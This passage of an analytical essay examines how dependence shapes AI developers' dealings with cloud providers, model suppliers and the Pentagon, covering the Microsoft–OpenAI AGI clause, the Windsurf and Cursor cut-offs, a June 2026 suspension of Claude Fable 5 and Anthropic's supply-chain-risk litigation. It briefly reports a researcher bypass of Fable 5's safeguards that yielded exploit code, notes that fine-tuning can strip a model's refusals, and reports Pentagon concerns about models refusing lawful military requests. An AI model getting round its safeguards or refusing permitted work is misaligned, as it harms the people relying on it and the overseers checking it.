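| Microsoft's access to research methods | Part of its technology rights | Until the panel confirms AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Only what Microsoft needs to sell the models |
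| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Tightly limited | Allowed for products other than the API, and for national security customers | Allowed for everything, with launches on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | Same share through 2030, up to a cap |

In October 2025, OpenAI was under pressure to agree. It needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and could lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Requiring a panel to confirm AGI removed that risk, and the extended licence let Microsoft keep its rights to the models even if the panel did so. After these changes, the clause mostly concerned exclusivity, research methods and money.

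Dependence is a good explanation for this retreat. Microsoft could block something that OpenAI needed by a fixed date, and it obtained major concessions on the clause that threatened it. But OpenAI also gained from the agreement. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies and release certain open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In turn, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Without knowing how highly each side valued these terms, we cannot tell how much of the clause OpenAI conceded under pressure rather than in exchange for these gains.

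Two limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology were also fairly weak. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI came with "appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define. A cap on computing would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared AGI, but the cap was far above the computing then used to train leading systems. Microsoft also kept its rights to the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and to the code for fine-tuning them. A company with both can technically train away a model's refusals, even if its contract requires guardrails.

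On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (Willison, 2026), but two months later the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI had meanwhile made a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion and supply OpenAI with its Trainium chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI also wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft feared that this would breach the Azure contract, and the disagreement led directly to the new negotiations, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder cites. Microsoft considered legal action but did not take any.

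OpenAI gave up the rest of the AGI clause when it was becoming less dependent on Microsoft. It had a pledge from Amazon and a valuation of $852 billion, so it probably didn't need Microsoft's money to survive, but it wanted access to customers on other clouds. In a leaked memo quoted in Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". OpenAI appears to have traded a restriction on Microsoft for relief from Microsoft's exclusive rights. Dependence still helps explain the outcome, because those rights dated from the years when OpenAI needed Microsoft most.

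OpenAI also used the April negotiations to tighten one restriction on Microsoft, which will now receive only the research it needs to sell OpenAI's models. This protects OpenAI from a partner that is increasingly a competitor. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported in June that Microsoft had begun to compete directly with its own models. Greater independence evidently made OpenAI better able to restrict Microsoft, but OpenAI used that ability to guard its trade secrets. The published terms contain no new limit on what Microsoft's customers may do with the models.

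### The provider's case for stable rights

Microsoft has a strong argument against the clause it removed. In 2019 it invested in OpenAI, which had little revenue, and then built machines specifically to train OpenAI's models. Under the original terms, OpenAI could have ended much of the benefit to Microsoft by declaring, on its own judgment and whenever it chose, that it had reached AGI. This was the hold-up problem with the roles reversed, because the cloud provider was in the position of the printing press owner.

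Customers would have suffered too. A hospital or bank that builds software on a model from Azure needs to know the model will still be available next year. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". If providers can't count on keeping what they pay for, they will invest less or charge more, leaving developers with less computing power for safety research and products.

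This argument is weaker for the machines than for the products. One provider wrote in internal documents seen by FTC staff that its investment had little downside, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the developer failed. Demand for AI computing has been high enough to make that believable. Software and customer relationships built around one developer's model would be harder to reuse.

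A provider's need for stability is a good reason to object to a developer's power to end the licence or rewrite the rules at will. It is a much weaker reason to object to a ban on surveillance that both sides agreed to at the start, since the provider could take the ban into account before it invested. A fixed rule would also protect the developer from later pressure to relax it. But neither side can foresee every use of a technology that changes this quickly, so any agreement has to say who decides about new uses. Microsoft and OpenAI could each reasonably object to leaving that decision entirely to the other.

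How a provider is paid can affect how it responds to a restriction. According to a source quoted by The Irish Times, the April agreement gives Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's product revenue, including sales through rival clouds, up to the cap. Microsoft therefore loses less when an OpenAI customer moves from Azure to Amazon. But it still loses its share when a rule turns a customer away completely, so it has a reason to oppose strict usage policies even where it isn't the reseller.

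### Whether three rivals give more freedom than one

Anthropic never gave a single cloud provider the exclusive position that Microsoft had at OpenAI. It announced Google as a "preferred" provider in February 2023 and gave Amazon the same title in September. By October, the word "preferred" had disappeared from the February announcement, according to OODA Loop's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence* (2023), although spokespeople for Google and Anthropic said the companies' relationship had not changed. Microsoft became a third partner in late 2025.

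Having several providers should reduce what Larkspur loses by refusing one of them. In the earlier example, it made 40% of its $10 billion in sales through a single cloud and risked $1.5 billion if that cloud dropped its model. If it splits those sales equally among three clouds, a break with one puts $500 million at risk. If half of the affected customers then buy the model from another cloud, the loss falls to $250 million. At the same 30% chance of retaliation, the expected loss is $75 million instead of $450 million, so Larkspur could afford to keep a ban that it valued at only $100 million.

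The calculation assumes that the other two clouds are willing and able to serve the customers. Their willingness depends on the restriction. If one provider wants to sell a surveillance service that Larkspur forbids, its rivals gain when Larkspur moves business to them, and they may not object to the ban if they don't sell such a service. But all three big clouds develop their own AI models, so none would welcome a rule against learning from Larkspur's outputs. If all three objected to a restriction and retaliated at the same time, Larkspur would again risk the full $1.5 billion, and its customers would have no other large cloud to move to. This could happen without coordination, since each provider could decide to retaliate for its own reasons.

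Parity terms can strengthen or weaken Larkspur's restrictions on its cloud providers. If Larkspur has promised equal treatment to all three clouds, it may have to extend an exemption for one to the others, so giving in would have wider consequences. The promise also gives Larkspur a reason for refusing that the provider can understand. A restriction that applies equally to all three doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage, so each has less reason to object. But if one provider negotiates a loose policy at the beginning, parity could spread that policy to the rest.

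Spare capacity is harder to find than a willing provider. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (October 2026) cited reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought that using several providers gave Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has. He also distinguished capacity that a company has only contracted for from capacity that already has power, permits and a connection, which is the only kind that can replace a departing provider's machines.

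Anthropic's cloud providers can also see its pricing and commercial terms. According to Reuters, Anthropic warns in its filing that this could influence how they allocate computing capacity. A provider that disliked one of Anthropic's restrictions could give priority to another customer and cite a shortage. When chips really are scarce, Anthropic would find it hard to tell whether the shortage was the real reason.

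On the other hand, two of the three, Google and Amazon, would lose a great deal if they harmed Anthropic. Google has invested about $23 billion in it. Amazon recorded pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Stakes that large make an open break less likely, but they do little to prevent either company from quietly giving the next batch of chips to someone else.

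Anthropic has obtained the right to require data sharing for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at least one condition that makes its models harder for Amazon to sell. OpenAI depended far more on one cloud when it let Microsoft sell its models under Microsoft's own terms, which fits the idea that having more partners gives a developer more freedom. But Anthropic set its condition in 2026, when its models were in great demand and misuse was a bigger concern, and either could explain the difference. The condition also mainly affects Amazon's customers. There has been no public dispute in which Anthropic refused something that Amazon, Google or Microsoft wanted to do with Claude itself.

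## When the partner is a model supplier

Suppose again that Larkspur has no model of its own and sells an application for searching records. Every search sends a customer's question, and often some of the records, to another company's model. Larkspur might want to forbid this supplier from training on the material or keeping it after the model answers. It might also want several months' notice before the supplier changes or retires the model, since even a better model could miss records that the old one found. The supplier can also see which kinds of search are popular, so Larkspur might want it to promise not to launch a rival product.

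Some model suppliers compete with their customers. Cursor, a code editor, runs on models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. When SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June 2026, Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the rival coding tools SpaceX hoped to challenge.

### Why standard terms mostly bind the customer

A supplier with thousands of customers writes one set of terms for nearly all of them, mainly to protect itself. A customer who uses the model for fraud can embarrass the supplier or get it sued, so the terms list forbidden uses and let the supplier suspend accounts. The supplier also makes a few promises to customers. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' data by default.

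Larkspur would find it hard to enforce such a promise. The supplier handles every request and can close Larkspur's account within seconds, while Larkspur cannot see what happens to its data on the supplier's machines. Larger customers can negotiate, but this may not give them much more power over the supplier. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they comply with OpenAI's terms.

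A supplier can also tighten its terms when it releases a new model, as Anthropic did with its 30-day data retention rule for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Cursor had attracted developers partly by agreeing that nobody would retain their data, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. A company that has promised its users this must either make an exception for Fable 5 or do without it.

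The supplier has a good argument for refusing to be bound on these points. Anthropic says it needs the data to investigate jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards. A supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw also has to change the model or its safeguards quickly, which it couldn't do if every customer were entitled to six months' notice. This argument doesn't apply to training on customers' data or to launching a rival product.

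There is almost no public evidence of companies trying to restrict their model supplier. In the well-documented disputes, a supplier cut off a customer. These disputes show that a supplier can impose a loss, which is the first step of the argument about dependence, but they give little evidence of whether customers hold back for fear of that loss. Contracts are private, and a company that dislikes a supplier's terms may choose another supplier without announcing why.

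### Windsurf

Windsurf made a code editor similar to Cursor, and many of its users preferred Claude. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf bought what it could from other companies that host Claude, but stopped offering the models to its free users.

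Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said two days later that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for customers it expected to keep. Both reasons are plausible, and neither involves anything Windsurf had done. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Another AI company, Cognition, then bought Windsurf and announced that the editor had full access to Claude again.

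After Anthropic cut off Windsurf, any company that relied on Claude could see how quickly Anthropic might withdraw it. The cut-off wasn't retaliation, because Windsurf hadn't tried to restrict Anthropic.

### Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November and said it would supply no new models before then. Their contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner.

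OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had to be sure customers would use its next model, Astra, as its terms require. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a way to compete and strengthened OpenAI's own Codex.

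Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic. Truell had reason to play down the loss, and traffic doesn't show how many people chose Cursor because it offered every leading model. Still, a company that sends about 95% of its traffic elsewhere is in a much better position than Windsurf was.

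On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off, and set no new end date according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement puts stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but neither company published those protections or the financial terms.

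OpenAI may have used the threat of withdrawal to get a restriction it wanted. But it did not explain why it changed its mind, and Clubic repeats other guesses from TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the sales before its own share offering, and SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI. If OpenAI gave way for either reason, its need for a partner would have made it less willing to hold firm, but nobody has confirmed this.

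In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf when OpenAI, a rival, was about to buy it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that in August 2026, when another rival, SpaceX, owned Cursor, Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor and called Cursor a trusted partner. Unlike OpenAI, SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing.

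Dependence could explain why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf, because cutting off Cursor would have offended SpaceX, a supplier Anthropic needs. But Anthropic also had more sales to lose at Cursor, where Claude already handled a large share of traffic. Anthropic may also have seen OpenAI as the more dangerous competitor. The size of the SpaceX contract became public only in October, so it is unclear how much Anthropic was counting on SpaceX in August.

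### The order of June 2026

A supplier can also cut off its customers because a government orders it to. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, it was ordered to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

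The government feared that hostile actors could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. If a model can help attack computer systems, a government has good reason to act before the developer has finished investigating, because it can't undo the damage afterwards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was minor and that the order followed no transparent process. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding.

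The government allowed a group of more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often in ordinary coding. Requests it blocks go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A product built on Fable 5 might therefore behave differently than it had in June, even though the company that built the product had changed nothing.

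Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and suggests that the company wanted better relations before its share sale. That motive would fit the argument about dependence. However, Anthropic had already worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years, and said it wanted them to become part of formal regulation.

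Customers had no part in this dispute, and even a contract guaranteeing six months' notice would not have protected them, because Anthropic had to obey the order at once. A second American supplier might not have helped either. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

The suspension tested customers only mildly. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies could have rebuilt a product around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Jan Karstens told ITPro that teams which had assumed any model might become unavailable "barely noticed", while the rest had to scramble, though he gave no figures. If the government had suspended every Claude model, even the prepared teams would have needed a model from another company.

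### Replacing one model with another

Changing models can take more than editing one line of code, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions, refuse different requests and format their answers in ways that other software can't process. To move its application, Larkspur would run past searches with known correct results on the new model and count the records the model missed or wrongly included. Larkspur would then rewrite its instructions and repeat the test until the results were good enough.

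A model supplier's customers may have to do their own checks before switching models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies affected by the June order to find every tool that called the suspended models, including through automatic fallbacks. It also advised them to consider their promises to customers, data rules, validation procedures and any sector regulations before they switched.

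The time this takes determines how much a cut-off costs. Suppose Larkspur needs ten weeks to adapt and re-test its application, can't sell it without a tested model, and earns $1 million a week after costs. With five days' notice, as Windsurf had, it would lose more than nine weeks' earnings, or over $9 million. With the eleven weeks that OpenAI first gave Cursor, it could finish before the cut-off and pay only for the work.

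If Larkspur kept a second model tested and ready, it could survive even five days' notice without much harm. It could then insist that its supplier delete customers' data, and leave if the supplier refused. But it would have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed, and leaving would help only if the second supplier offered better terms. If both suppliers insist on keeping data for 30 days, Larkspur has no more say over retention than it would with one.

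Some substitutes replace only part of what a company has lost. OpenAI suggested that Cursor's users connect their own OpenAI accounts to the editor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* points out that this would have covered chat and some agent tasks, but not autocomplete or agents running in the cloud, and that users would have paid separately.

An open-weight model gives Larkspur more control because Larkspur runs its own copy. The model's developer can't see the searches, alter the copy or switch it off. Larkspur would no longer need the developer to make a promise about training or retention, though it might need one from the cloud provider whose machines it rents. It would also have to run its own safeguards, and a licence or a government could still forbid some uses. An open-weight model may be less capable than the best closed ones, but a record search may not need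 the most capable model.

An application company that builds its own model no longer needs an outside supplier, but few can afford to build one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceX and was already offering it when OpenAI gave notice in August that it would stop supplying Cursor. The new model made Cursor less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, but SpaceX now both owns Cursor and supplies its model, so Cursor can hardly refuse SpaceX anything.

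## When the partner is a government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

There is almost no public evidence of a cloud provider or model supplier punishing a company for restricting it. But in 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work after Anthropic refused to drop two usage restrictions, and the lawsuits that followed revealed much of the two sides' private negotiations.

### The contract and the demand

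American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to help build AI into the department's work. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human deciding to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time, and government customers had only praise for Claude's performance.

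That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that would let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The objection to weapons could disappear as models improved, but the one to surveillance was harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's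 clause, because Anthropic was saying that some lawful uses should still be off limits.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general policy. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law that could have compelled Dow to make napalm, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

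Both threats made it harder for Anthropic to refuse, although one implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the other that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

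### The directives and designations

Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He added that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

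Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two separate laws on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the risk had grown when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of a designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

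Contractors reacted before any court had ruled on what the orders meant. Firms that had built Claude into their government work began assessing whether to replace it. One of Anthropic's partners moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, although that agency has no military role. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. A contractor in that position may find it safer to drop a supplier than to risk its Pentagon business, so such an order can do more damage than its legal force would suggest.

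Read literally, Hegseth's order would also have barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft from selling Claude or renting computing power to Anthropic while they served the military. Anthropic's revenue figures show no sign that they stopped selling Claude. The three clouds still brought in nearly half of its sales in the first half of 2026, which includes the four weeks before a court blocked the order. They may have withdrawn Claude only from military customers, which total sales wouldn't reveal. Amazon and Google also had good reason to wait for the courts because they own stakes in Anthropic.

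### One dispute under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, but that other claims generally have to start in another court. Anthropic therefore challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the orders from Trump and Hegseth before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

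The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Congress passed the first version of § 3252 in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems, and it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 is part of the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to an analysis for contractors published by Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. A company that openly limits its own product is hard to describe as an adversary, but "any person" clearly includes it, so the dispute under § 4713 was mainly about whether the company's limits count as manipulation.

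The early rulings blocked one designation and left the other in force. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked all the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

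Judge Lin decided her case on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She ruled that the company did not meet the definition in § 3252, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. The government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden flaw, although the Pentagon tests each model before using it.

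On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the two judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. They held that a risk under § 4713 does not have to be malicious. They did not dispute Judge Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none.

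| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | "An adversary" (§ 3252) | "Any person" (§ 4713) |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
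| What was the result? | Struck down the designation and the wider orders | Left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts |

The rulings interpret two different laws and are compatible on that level, but they conflict over the facts. For example, the majority took Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as evidence that it might refuse military users too. But Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version and that nobody there had accused Anthropic of malice.

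The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Judge Lin found that the dispute arose from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software contractor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's best factual point, Katsas's statement that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system might "fail to engage". Anthropic cannot alter a model it has already delivered, but it does train the next one. The Pentagon's own tests should catch many unwanted refusals if the testers think to try the right situations.

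### Punished for speaking or for refusing

Anthropic claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Judge Lin agreed, largely because of the timing and the officials' words. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years. Nobody there had called Anthropic untrustworthy until the dispute reached the press, and the directives came the day after Amodei's public statement. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and in his memo Michael counted its dealings with the press as part of the risk.

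The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise, because the private talks had remained respectful and Michael still hoped for a deal after the public punishment. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had then acted against the company, but saw no causal link between the two. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, as any customer might.

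On either account, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restricting or criticising it, but the disagreement matters for the next developer that wants to refuse. If Judge Lin is right about the cause, a developer that refuses quietly may lose only the contract. If the majority is right, staying quiet offers no protection, because § 4713 allows the government to exclude a company for the refusal itself.

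Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to that consequence in her dissent. She thought § 4713 required the same malicious intent as § 3252, and that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

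The majority's reading of "person" is stronger, because Congress could have written "adversary" if it had wanted the narrower meaning. But Henderson's reading better fits "sabotage" and "manipulate", which are odd words for a limit that the buyer knew about before signing. Under that reading, the government could still respond to unsatisfactory terms in the usual way, by buying from someone else.

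On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

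Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. That pattern may not hold, since on 2 December Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported that the same court had declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations.

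### The Pentagon's case against being restricted

Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to decide what those forces may do, and courts can stop the military if it breaks the law. Anthropic's leaders don't answer to voters, yet the company wanted to forbid surveillance that might be legal. If the law on surveillance is out of date, as Amodei argued, elected legislators can change it. Hegseth made this point when he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The problem would also grow with the number of suppliers, because a military that accepted different restrictions from every maker of software, radios and aircraft would struggle to know what it was allowed to do with its own equipment.

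The Pentagon's second concern was reliability in combat. If a model refuses a request during an attack, a commander may have no time to find another tool, and people may die. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Testing reduces this danger but can't eliminate it, because nobody can predict everything a large model will do. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

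Exceptions to the rules raised a similar worry. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have regarded this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to ask a company for permission. It could also be unclear which uses were forbidden. A missile defence system, for example, has to react faster than a person can, and the two sides might disagree about whether it was an autonomous weapon.

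In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

Michael extended the argument to contractors on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of the interview, he said that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons developers are exactly who is in the Pentagon's supply chain. These prohibitions are broader than the two Anthropic insisted on keeping in its Pentagon contract. But a contractor using the ordinary commercial version would be under stricter terms than the Pentagon itself, so Michael's concern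 may have been justified for some suppliers.

This is a strong argument for buying from another company and for making every supplier disclose its limits before the military comes to rely on it, but a much weaker one for stopping a contractor from using Claude in its accounts department or for removing Claude from the Treasury. The measures the D.C. Circuit upheld are closer to what the argument supports. Under § 4713, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of work on its contracts, but according to the Mondaq analysis, a contractor can generally still use them in unrelated business.

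### The military's dependence on Claude

When the dispute began, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The military also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed. The six-month transition is further evidence of dependence, since the Pentagon would presumably have immediately stopped using a supplier it considered dangerous if it could have.

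Replacing Claude seems to have taken longer than Hegseth planned. The removal order of 5 March allowed until about 1 September, but the Mondaq analysis puts the deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic at 30 September, seven months after Hegseth's directive. On 20 November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, but he did not say that it had stopped using Claude altogether. If he was right, the military had replaced Claude in combat-related work in less than nine months. Anthropic's security vetting had taken 18 months, so the Pentagon either moved unusually quickly or chose suppliers already well on the way to approval.

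The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic little power. Anthropic could not switch off the models it had delivered, so it could withhold only future versions, technical help and perhaps new licences. Trump had also threatened legal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during the transition. The Pentagon's need for Claude may explain why Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei on 4 March, but it didn't protect Anthropic from punishment.

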